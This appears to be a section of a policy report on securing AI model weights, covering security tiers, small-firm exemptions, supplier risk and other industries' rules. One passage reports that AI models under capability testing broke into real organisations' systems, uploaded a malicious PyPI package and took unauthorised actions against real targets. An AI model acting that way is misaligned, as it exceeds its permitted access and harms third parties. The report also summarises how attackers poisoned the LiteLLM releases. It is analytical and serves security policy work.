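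A prescriptive rule suits a small firm with no security specialists, because the firm can follow it and an inspector can check it without much judgement. But it is rigid, and a firm can satisfy every item while leaving open a route of attack that the rule doesn't list. An outcome-based rule avoids that problem but is hard to verify, since a theft can go unnoticed. SAFE-AI would have hackers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attack the highest-risk developers' systems, which is the most direct test of outcomes anyone has proposed.

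The bottom tier has no lower limit, so read literally, it would require a student with a tiny language model to certify something close to SL3. Elsewhere, Mitch and colleagues describe the law as covering only developers above a risk threshold, but Congress would have to write that threshold into the law. They also relied on technical standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet finished. Since December 2025, Europe has had a possible model for a prescriptive baseline in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

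SAFE-AI would put developer B from the previous section's invented examples, with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and $80 million in revenue, in the top tier. B would have to defend itself against states, which none of the three US state laws requires. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, but Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of yearly revenue, for instance 2%, to protect smaller firms. A 2% cap would limit B's fines to $1.6 million, about 1% of what it spent on training. The regulator could also halt training or deployment, which would be a much stronger deterrent for B.

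The same study compares SAFE-AI with three less strict options. The first would add security conditions to federal purchasing by extending FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. The second would have an industry consortium certify its members. The third would let developers regulate themselves, with government help on standards, threat intelligence, staff vetting and penetration testing.

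| Option | Developers covered | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | All high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Federal purchasing | Those that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that cooperate | Low | Low | None imposed |

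These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on interviews and case studies of seven security regimes. They seem right about coverage, which matters most for small developers. Only SAFE-AI would cover a capable start-up that sells nothing to the government and sees no benefit in a certificate. The help offered under the last option, such as free penetration tests, would still be useful to small firms, and a government could combine it with a compulsory floor.

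### The European Code of Practice

Europe already has a version of a security floor based on the attacker. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, gives developers of systemic-risk models a voluntary way to meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. A signatory sorts its risks into tiers, describes in advance what protection each tier will require, and reassesses the model before putting it on the market. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safety or security measures and assess the risk again.

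Commitment 6 deals with theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, the firm's own insiders, and any other attackers it expects given what its models can do. An appendix recommends measures in five groups:

- general security, such as multifactor login and prompt software updates
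- protection of unreleased weights, including a register of every stored copy and encryption in storage and in transit
- limits on which people and programs can reach the weights
- precautions against insiders, such as background checks
- assurance, including outside security reviews and attempts to break in

A signatory to the Code may replace a recommended measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The Code's minimum list of attackers to defend against is close to that of SL3. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), by the AI model evaluator METR, is a sample policy for a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the Code. One version similarly sets SL3 goals as the minimum, with higher requirements for riskier models. METR does not present the sample as its own recommendation.

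The chapter offers smaller companies simpler ways to comply, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. This is the right kind of simplification, because less reporting does not make the weights easier to steal. It may also matter to more firms than the drafters planned for. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the stricter duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission to update the threshold.

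Developers' own security policies are a poor substitute for a common floor. According to Mitch and colleagues, the frameworks that frontier companies have published often draw on a patchwork of standards, some of which were written without wide consultation. Two companies can both promise strong security but have different attackers in mind. Naming a security level, as the specimen does, at least lets outsiders compare the promises.

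### Grading assets within a company

A company doesn't need the same protection for everything it owns. The most detailed public scheme for grading protection within one firm is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit works with security staff from frontier laboratories, former government officials and data centre companies on protection against the most capable states.

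The grading begins with "covered models", which the developer designates because their capabilities pass a threshold it has set. These models count as critical assets, as do research and software that would help an attacker build a comparable model. The weights of covered models go into "weight enclaves", which run only the few programs that need direct access to them, and only after someone has tested and cryptographically signed the code. Researchers can experiment more freely outside the enclaves, on a network that is also cut off from the internet.

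The scheme then gives every position a sensitivity level based on what the person in it can access, from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. Staff at all levels fill in a long background questionnaire modelled on the form for US security clearances. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, they sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs, and SenL-4 adds notice of travel. Custodians at SenL-5 also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Only they may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be there together.

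Repeat checks occur every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The levels differ mostly in the depth of vetting and the intensity of monitoring. At the two highest levels, interviewers question both the employee and people who know the employee.

Private vetting has limits that a company cannot remove by spending more. Companies can't search intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against nation-states without government help. They also list unresolved questions about checking foreign staff and about how much monitoring privacy law allows in California and Illinois. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, likewise treats personnel security as an area where companies need government support.

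### One small developer, graded two ways

A hypothetical company has 40 employees and $12 million in yearly revenue. It has distilled and fine-tuned one model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The company sells access to this model through an API and has published an older, weaker model for download.

A rule that grades by company size would put the whole firm at the lowest level, say SL1, while one that grades by sensitivity would assign a level to each asset separately. The levels in the last column are a judgement about this invented firm, and another assessor might choose differently.

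| Asset | Graded by size | Graded by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the capable model | SL1 | SL3 at least: isolated servers, a restricted interface, two people to approve any copy |
| Test version without safeguards | SL1 | Same as above, and deletion once testing ends |
| Training code and research notes | SL1 | SL2 or SL3, depending on how much they would help a rival rebuild the model |
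| Weights of the published model | SL1 | No secrecy; a way for users to verify their copies |
| Payroll and website | SL1 | SL1, on a separate network |

SAFE-AI could also put the capable model in its lowest tier, if the regulator counted only the compute that the firm itself used.

Grading by sensitivity lets the company concentrate its security spending. Perhaps four of the 40 employees need to administer the weights and another eight need to run experiments through the interface, which leaves 28 with no access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which is easy for a company this small but would be hard for a large laboratory.

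Protecting assets at different levels works only if they are actually separated. An attacker who takes over an accountant's laptop may be able to reach the weights across the network, and a forgotten copy on a researcher's machine can be stolen however well the firm protects the official one. A firm that cannot keep its networks apart should protect everything at the level of its most sensitive asset, though it then loses most of the savings.

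The firm still has a financial reason to underrate the model's sensitivity. One remedy, which RAND mentions, is to strictly protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. An outside assessor would also help.

### Whether the upper levels are within reach

Critics of demanding security floors can argue that the upper levels are unaffordable, or unattainable at any price. They have strong evidence in the case of SL5, which RAND said in 2024 was "currently not possible" to achieve and would probably require help from the national security community.

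The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs assume that nobody will physically attack the chip. Chip makers need years to change this. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against states, or reliably detect poisoned training data.

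MATS, a research training programme, reports in a biography of the task force's head that her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories. But in July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed formalising SL5 as a project for someone to take on.

The draft SL5 standard is also meant for a particular kind of business, a laboratory that uses its best models internally, especially to automate its own research, on a network with no outside connection. The 40-person company makes its money by answering customers' requests over the internet, which it could not do on such a network. It also would not have the staff, because keeping two custodians in a secure area around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time people before holidays and illness.

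The criticism is much weaker against SL1 and SL2, where experts largely agree on the controls and many organisations already have most of them. SL4 falls in between. It requires real sacrifices in convenience and productivity, and the experts disagreed about which are worth making.

SL3 is the difficult level for a floor that covers small developers. It can be met with existing technology, but it requires constant monitoring, well-funded outside testing and staff with experience of determined attackers. If this takes ten specialists at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $4 million a year. That is about 2% of the nearly $170 million that Developer B spent on training, but a third of the 40-person company's annual revenue. If distillation let the smaller company build its model for $2 million, it would spend twice as much on security every year as it had spent on the model.

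Cheaper training makes the affordability problem worse because it lowers the cost of building a dangerous model but not the cost of guarding one. Exempting the company would leave its weights at SL1. It would be better to let the company keep and run the model in a facility that a larger provider has already secured to SL3, and pay a share of the cost of guards, monitoring and testing. The company would still have to control its own staff's access, and each model the provider took in would make it a more attractive target.

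## Whether exempt small firms become weak points in the supply chain

A large developer can guard its own premises to SL3 and still lose something valuable through a thirty-person firm it hired. Critics of size exemptions expect attackers to look for such firms. They are right when the small firm holds something worth stealing and attackers can work out that it is exempt. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support this argument less than one might expect. Suppliers were a weakness in all of them, but those suppliers do not develop frontier models, so the laws on model developers would not have covered them, whatever their size.

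### What suppliers can reach

Leading developers buy in much of their work, and the firms they buy it from have very different kinds of access.

| Kind of firm | Access it usually has | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | Training examples and grading instructions that it prepares for developers | Clues to how a developer trains its models; personal data about the people who do the work |
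| Evaluator | Use of unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards off | Use of an unprotected model; early knowledge of its weaknesses |
| Software maintainer | None of its own, but its code runs on the developer's machines | Passwords and keys from every firm that installs the code |
| Analytics vendor | Records of who uses the developer's service | Names and addresses for phishing |
| Cloud provider | The machines that store or run the weights | Possibly the weights themselves |
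| Fine-tuner | A modified model, usually based on a downloaded one, and customers' data | The modified weights; a closed model's weights only if the developer handed over a copy |

Among a developer's suppliers, only the cloud provider and some fine-tuners hold weights, and most of the clouds that host the leading models belong to some of the largest companies in the world. Most small suppliers pose an indirect danger. For example, attackers can use a stolen customer list to make a phishing email more convincing. A maintainer of free software may have no dealings with the developer, but whoever controls the software's code can read the passwords stored on any machine that runs it.

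### When the weakest member decides

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a flat, circular island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall along his own land. The island floods if the sea rises above the lowest stretch, so anyone who builds higher than that wastes his effort. He contrasted this with a ring of missile batteries firing at a single incoming missile, where one hit is enough even if every other battery misses.

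Hal Varian applied both cases to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) and compared them with a third, in which everyone's efforts add up. In the weakest-link case, the party that gains least from security relative to what it costs them sets the level of security for everyone, because nobody else has a reason to do more. In an AI supply chain that party will often be a small firm, since security takes a larger share of its revenue and most of the loss from a theft falls on its customer.

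All three cases occur in AI. If twenty firms each hold a copy of the weights, a thief needs only one of them, so security depends on the weakest link. Finding flaws in shared software depends on total effort, since each tester may find something the others missed. Catching a malicious software release depends on the best shot. Once one researcher notices it and the library that distributes it takes it down, everyone who has not yet installed it is safe from it, even if they are careless about security. An exemption therefore does the most harm where small firms hold copies or keys, and little harm where they would only have added to a common effort.

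One firm's carelessness can also weaken another's reasons to invest. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, in *Interdependent Security* (2003), took the example of an airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in. A bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline, and the less the other airlines screen, the less the first one gets for its money. The same reasoning applies to weights. Let p be the yearly chance of a theft directly from the developer, q the chance of a theft through its suppliers, and L the loss. If a second theft adds no further loss, preventing the direct theft is worth

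p × (1 − q) × L

because in a share q of the years the weights would have leaked anyway. Suppose that p is 5%, L is $100 million, and the controls that would prevent a direct theft cost $4 million a year. With perfectly secure suppliers, the controls are worth $5 million and the developer buys them. If q is 33%, they are worth about $3.3 million and it doesn't. A real laboratory has other reasons to protect its weights, including its reputation and, in Europe, the law. Still, weak suppliers can lower security at firms that no rule exempts.

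### Twenty suppliers

Suppose 20 suppliers each have independent access to a developer's weights, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing them to an intruder. The chance that no supplier loses them in a year is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 33%. A minimum security standard that cut every supplier's risk to 0.5% would reduce the total to about 10%. If the standard covered 15 suppliers and exempted five, which stayed at 2%, the total would be about 16%. The exempt firms, a quarter of the suppliers, would account for more than half of the remaining risk.

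These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes attacks fall on each firm regardless of how well it protects itself, whereas thieves who want a particular model choose where to try. Suppose each percentage is the chance that one serious attempt succeeds, and that attackers can make 20 attempts a year. If they make one attempt on each supplier, the totals above don't change. If they know which five firms are exempt and make four attempts on each, the chance of a theft rises from 16% to 33%. That is the same as with no floor at all, so the other 15 firms' spending on protection would not have reduced the risk.

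The developer can also reduce the number of suppliers that can reach the weights.

| Arrangement | One attempt on each of the 20 suppliers | All 20 attempts on the weakest firms with access |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 have access, 2% per attempt | 33% | 33% |
| All 20 have access, 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| All 20 have access, 15 at 0.5% and 5 exempt at 2% | 16% | 33% |
| Two have access, 2% | 4% | 33% |
| Two have access, 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
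| Two have access, 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |

Limiting access to two firms reduces the risk from attackers who strike at random more than a security floor for all 20 would, even if the two firms improve nothing. It does not help by itself if attackers know which two firms to try. It is still useful because a developer has the resources to protect two firms far better than it could protect 20, and the last row shows the result if that effort succeeds. The kind of access also matters, because an evaluator that queries a model on the developer's own servers has no model file to lose, and the developer can close the account when the test ends.

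The suppliers also run the same software, which is another reason their risks are not independent, and the table leaves this out. Suppose one shared tool fails in 2% of years, and each failure leads to a breach at all 20 firms. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 2% instead of 33%, although the average number of firms breached per year is 0.4 either way. The first theft of model weights does most of the damage, so a shared failure is less harmful than independent ones if each firm's own risk stays the same. It is no better for passwords and customer records, because each additional breach creates new victims and attackers can use what they steal from one firm to enter the next.

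### An analytics vendor and a testing firm

Mixpanel supplied OpenAI with statistics on how people used the website for its API. In November 2025, an intruder copied customer data from Mixpanel's systems. Apostol's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* attributes the break-in to phishing by text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

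The damage was small because Mixpanel had access to little sensitive data. OpenAI could perhaps have limited that access further, since most website statistics don't require a customer's name. No exemption in AI law was involved, because Mixpanel is not an AI developer. A minimum security requirement might have stopped the intruder, depending on its wording. SL1 calls for multifactor login, but a phishing message can trick an employee into handing over a one-time code along with the password. A physical security key is much harder to phish.

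In the incidents at Irregular, which tests AI models for hacking ability, the intruders were the models themselves. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic explained that its prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the models exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. One of them also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

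Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. All three were running without their cybersecurity safeguards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms, because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do. Such failures were rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). But the earliest dated from April, and Anthropic looked for them only in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

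OpenAI and Meta had the same problem with Irregular, so one fault at a specialist firm affected three of the largest developers. Martin reports that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the fault had affected any other clients.

Nothing in these accounts connects the fault with Irregular's size. Two departments of the same company could have had the same misunderstanding about a network connection. A minimum standard for protecting weights would not have prevented it, because RAND's levels deal only with theft. A firm could meet SL3 in full and still test models on a machine connected to the internet. A simple rule would probably have worked. Before each test, testers would have to try to reach an outside website from the test machine and stop if they succeeded. Anthropic could have made that check as easily as Irregular.

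### Poisoned software

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. It needs keys to those companies' services, which makes it a good target for attackers who want to steal those keys. Attackers got malicious code into its official releases twice in 2026.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got the means to publish the poisoned versions through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. The attackers probably chose a scanner deliberately. A researcher quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* said that the group responsible,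 TeamPCP, had been attacking security tools because they run where firms keep valuable credentials.

*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco.

One victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. The gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code. Mercor has not confirmed that figure, and it is unclear how the gang obtained the data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets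 at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. The fear was that the thieves had learned how leading laboratories train their models, knowledge that the draft SL5 standard can count as a critical asset.

Mercor had raised $350 million the previous October, so it could have afforded good security. The laws on model developers would not have covered Mercor, Mixpanel or Irregular, whatever their size.

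A basic security floor could have helped Mercor if it included the right control. LiteLLM found that the March attack did not affect customers who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, because the image specified an exact version of each component instead of fetching the newest. Most security floors, including SL1 and the European Code of Practice, recommend prompt software updates, but a firm that installed every new version at once was the most likely to install the poisoned one. Waiting a day before installing anything except urgent security fixes would have avoided both the March attack and the October one.

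By October, LiteLLM had much better controls. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private repository for building releases, cryptographic signatures, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Even so, on 21 October the company's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. The malicious release included the Docker images, which had been safe in March. Customers using the company's private paid registry were not affected.

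LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched flaw but then traced the attack to a mistake in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter an internal system and found a login token there that belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub account, where it keeps its code.
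3. With the owner's powers, the attacker ran programs that extracted similar tokens from two engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish a release together. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

PyPI withdrew the poisoned version in under two hours, after about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the attack, the thief was testing stolen AWS keys to see which AI models the keys could be used to run.

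LiteLLM's small size may have played a part. According to IT-Administrator, the team relaxed the rule so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes to customers every day. A company with a larger release staff might not have needed to. A minimum standard that only listed required controls would probably not have helped, because LiteLLM could have passed an inspection for signatures, a way of reporting leaked keys and a two-person rule. The two-person rule checked for two tokens, which one attacker could hold, rather than two people. A tester hired to search the company's public files for working keys would have had more than four months to find this one.

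Defenders of exemptions can reply that large organisations also failed in 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In May, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, which didn't affect LiteLLM because it does not use the package. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions against real targets. These cases show that size doesn't guarantee security, but they don't establish that small firms are equally secure. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare them, which are the number of attacks that firms of each size face and the share that succeed.

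### A small firm with a dangerous model of its own

All these incidents involved suppliers. By contrast, a small developer that builds a capable model itself, like the hypothetical 40-person company whose model is very good at breaking into networks, holds its own weights, so no larger firm can limit its access to them. Its customers also have little reason to care if someone steals a copy.

The same arithmetic applies to rival developers as to suppliers. Suppose that five companies hold models that are equally good at hacking, and that attackers try to steal each model once a year. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is about 2.5%. If one company is exempt from the security requirements and the chance of success against it stays at 2%, the total rises to about 3.9%. If the attackers make all five attempts on the exempt company,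 it rises to nearly 10%. The other four companies' security spending protects their own businesses but does little for a hospital attacked with the stolen model.

This is the stronger argument against exempting firms by size, but less evidence supports it. None of the incidents above was a theft of a small developer's weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed theft from a developer of any size. The argument relies on reasoning about what attackers would choose to do, and it is weaker if they can download an equally capable open-weight model instead of stealing one.

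Small developers of ordinary models create no such problem. If a start-up's model can do nothing that a free one can't, a thief gains the start-up's trade secrets and the public loses very little. Mitch and colleagues recommend proportionality, which means fitting requirements to both a firm's level of risk and its capacity to meet them. The start-up's risk and capacity are both low, so both justify light requirements. The 40-person company has high risk and low capacity, which is a reason to help it with the cost instead of exempting it.

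### Duties passed down by contract

A law may not need to cover small suppliers directly. A large developer can write security duties into its contracts with them, as defence departments already require their contractors to do, and the law can hold the large developer responsible for the result. European law requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to secure it, and on a natural reading that duty still applies when the developer gives a copy to a careless supplier.

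One advantage of contracts is that the developer knows what each supplier can access, so it can require strict security from an evaluator that has an unprotected model and almost none from a firm that prints brochures. It can also act faster than most regulators. Meta had suspended its work with Mercor by 4 April, eleven days after the poisoned release. After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI stopped using the company and announced that it was raising its security requirements for all partners and vendors.

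But both companies acted after the damage was done, and the threat of losing a contract or paying compensation deters a small supplier only up to a point. A firm with $5 million in assets can lose no more to a $100 million claim than to a $5 million one. A developer will also demand only as much security as its own losses justify. If a stolen model would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $1 billion, the developer will base its contract terms on the $100 million. Mitch and colleagues studied security regimes in other industries, and the bodies that set up those regimes had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. There is no apparent reason to expect a different result with AI suppliers.

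A contract also cannot enforce a duty that both sides have misunderstood. Anthropic and Irregular had a business relationship and presumably an agreement about the tests, but the machines were still online. A developer therefore has to verify the important conditions itself. This is practical for the few suppliers that handle weights or models without safeguards, but not for several hundred vendors that each fill out a questionnaire.

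Contracts are least useful for shared software. The March attack passed from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor, and of those three only Mercor is known to have worked for the laboratories. Free software normally comes with a licence that disclaims all liability, so a company that downloads LiteLLM has no security promise to enforce. Developers can protect themselves by staying on specific versions, delaying updates and keeping such programs away from machines that can reach the weights. They could also pay for outside security testing of the free tools they depend on most, which would also protect the thousands of smaller firms that use the same tools and cannot afford the tests.

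## What other industries' security rules show about small firms

Hospitals, shops, arms makers and chemical plants have worked under security rules for years. The people who wrote those rules also had to decide how to treat firms with no security staff, and most did not simply exempt them.

| Rules | What decides a firm's duties | Treatment of small firms |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health care) | Handling patients' electronic records | Same duty, scaled to size, cost and risk |
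| PCI DSS (payment cards) | Handling card data | Same standard, but most assess themselves |
| CMMC (US defence contractors) | Sensitivity of the information held | No exemption for size |
| FedRAMP (cloud services for US agencies) | Harm that a breach would do | No exemption for size |
| CFATS (US chemical sites) | Quantity of dangerous chemicals held | No exemption for size |
| NIS2 (important services in the EU) | Sector and firm size | Mostly exempt, with exceptions |
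| FTC Safeguards Rule (US lenders and similar firms) | Number of customers on file | Exempt from some plans, tests and reports |

### One duty, scaled to the firm

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers both two-doctor practices and national insurers. Each may choose measures that suit its size, abilities, costs and risks, as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained when proposing tighter requirements in the Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). Under the current rule, a firm may skip an "addressable" measure it judges unreasonable in its circumstances, but it must record why and adopt a reasonable alternative if there is one.

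A loose security rule is evidently hard to tighten once an industry has organised around it. Many firms took "addressable" to mean optional, according to Faegre Drinker's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Updates*. HHS therefore proposed to make every measure mandatory and to add yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. HHS estimated the cost at $9 billion in the first year, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule*. More than 100 hospital systems and industry groups asked HHS to withdraw the plan, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. The plan was still pending in November 2026, and HHS now expects to take final action in July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*.

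A law that required AI developers to take "reasonable" precautions would probably be misread in the same way. Scaling requirements by size also suits health care better than AI, because a small clinic holds fewer records than a hospital, so a theft there usually harms fewer people.

### One standard, lighter checks

Card companies apply a single security standard, PCI DSS, to every merchant that handles card data, but larger merchants face stricter checks. Under Visa's scheme, a merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a formal yearly assessment, while a small shop fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. After a breach, the card company can move a small merchant into the top tier, which requires the formal assessment.

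A shop can also pass all card handling to a payment processor. It then never stores a card number and can fill in a much shorter questionnaire. The same approach would suit a small AI firm that can do its work through another company's servers, because it would have no weights to protect.

Passing an outside assessment does not guarantee that a company is secure. In 2013, thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, which had passed its assessment a few months earlier. They got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

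The card industry can also tolerate more theft than AI can, because a bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue a new one the same week, while nobody can revoke a stolen copy of a model. Letting millions of small merchants assess themselves may therefore be a reasonable risk for the card industry.

### Tiers by what a firm holds

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets a contractor's duties by the information it handles. A firm with only routine contract information must meet 15 basic requirements and certify its own compliance every year. A firm that holds "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, must meet 110 requirements, and most such contracts also require an outside assessment every three years. A few contractors whose information is of special interest to foreign states must meet 24 more and pass a government assessment.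 A ten-person machine shop with drawings of a missile part must meet the same requirements as a large manufacturer with the same drawings. FedRAMP likewise sorts cloud services into low, moderate and high classes by the harm a breach would do.

Of these regimes, CMMC and FedRAMP come closest to grading by sensitivity. Both can rely on a customer who owns the information and can label it, though the Pentagon's contracting offices did not consistently mark sensitive documents or tell contractors what they were holding, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). AI rules would have no such customer to rely on, so the developer or a regulator would have to grade the model's weights.

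Chemical risks are easier to grade because the quantity of a chemical is easy to measure. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a site that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department then ranked the sites by risk, and only high-risk sites had to write and follow a security plan. So most small sites had to do little more than file a report.

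This scheme's weakness was that it relied on sites to report themselves. In April 2013, a fire at a small fertiliser company in West, Texas, detonated its ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The company had told a state agency that it had 270 tons of the chemical but had never reported to Homeland Security. Under a compute threshold, as under CFATS, a simple number triggers a report and officials can then look more closely. A compute threshold would also miss any developer that did not know about the rule or ignored it. Congress let CFATS lapse in July 2023, so even a workable scheme may not last.

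### Size lines with exceptions

NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure, has the exemptions closest to those that small AI developers might want. It generally applies to firms with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. But it covers some firms of any size, including those that run the internet's domain name system or are a country's only provider of an essential service. Governments can therefore exempt most small firms and still cover the few whose failure would do great damage.

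An equivalent AI rule would exempt small developers unless they held a model with dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to identify those developers, and listing dangerous models is much harder than listing sectors. NIS2 also has a short record, since member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law and many missed the deadline.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers lenders, tax preparers, car dealers that arrange loans and other non-bank financial firms. It exempts small firms from some requirements based on how many consumers they hold information on, rather than how many staff they have. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers do not need a written risk assessment, a written plan for responding to incidents, regular penetration tests or a yearly report to the board. They must still encrypt customer data, control access to it and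 use multifactor login.

This exemption is better designed than most because it mainly removes paperwork and leaves the controls in place. Dropping the penetration test is harder to defend, since a small firm is less likely than a large one to find its own mistakes. Counting customer records, as the FTC does, would not work for AI. Five thousand records are worth less to a thief than five million, but a developer's only set of weights may be all the thief wants.

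### What auditors found when they checked

Most of these regimes rely at least partly on firms' own word, and the evidence on that is poor for firms of every kind.

Before CMMC, defence contractors agreed in their contracts to meet the 110 requirements, and the Pentagon did little to check that they did. For the 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out, for example because their contracts had expired or they kept the information on government systems. The audit covered the remaining nine and a tenth from an earlier audit.

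Of the ten contractors, seven did not enforce strong passwords, six did not fix known weaknesses promptly, and six did not protect sensitive information on removable media such as USB drives. The summary lists seven that failed to enforce multifactor login, but the detailed account names nine with gaps in its use. One contractor's system administrator said that multifactor login would be a financial hardship for small businesses, but the firm promised to install it by June 2019.

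The inspector general did not choose the sample to be statistically representative, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of all contractors had these faults. It also does not show that small firms did worse. The nine contractors from the sample held 3,374 defence contracts between them, which suggests at least some were large.

The Pentagon was slow to act on the findings. A September 2020 rule required contracting officers to verify security, but it excluded existing contracts unless they were extended, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022). In May 2025, nearly six years after the first audit, the office still listed two of that audit's recommendations as open.

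Health care has better evidence on firm size, though it is old. HHS audited 115 organisations in a pilot that ended in 2012, and 36 were in the smallest class, with revenue below $50 million. *HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits* (Rinker, 2013) presents the results on behalf of the office that enforces HIPAA. Of 59 providers checked on security, 58 had at least one problem. About two thirds of all organisations checked on security had no complete and accurate assessment of their risks.

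The smallest organisations struggled in all three areas the auditors examined: privacy, security and telling people about breaches. They accounted for 66% of the problems in the first 20 audits, according to Bricker's *Initial HIPAA Audit Report Provides Some Guidance, Identifies Top Risks*, which warned that 20 audits were too few to be statistically significant.

Part of the difference between small and large organisations may come from differences between healthcare providers and insurers. Doctors, hospitals and pharmacies had more than their share of problems, and they made up 24 of the 36 organisations in the smallest class but only 11 of the 26 in the largest.

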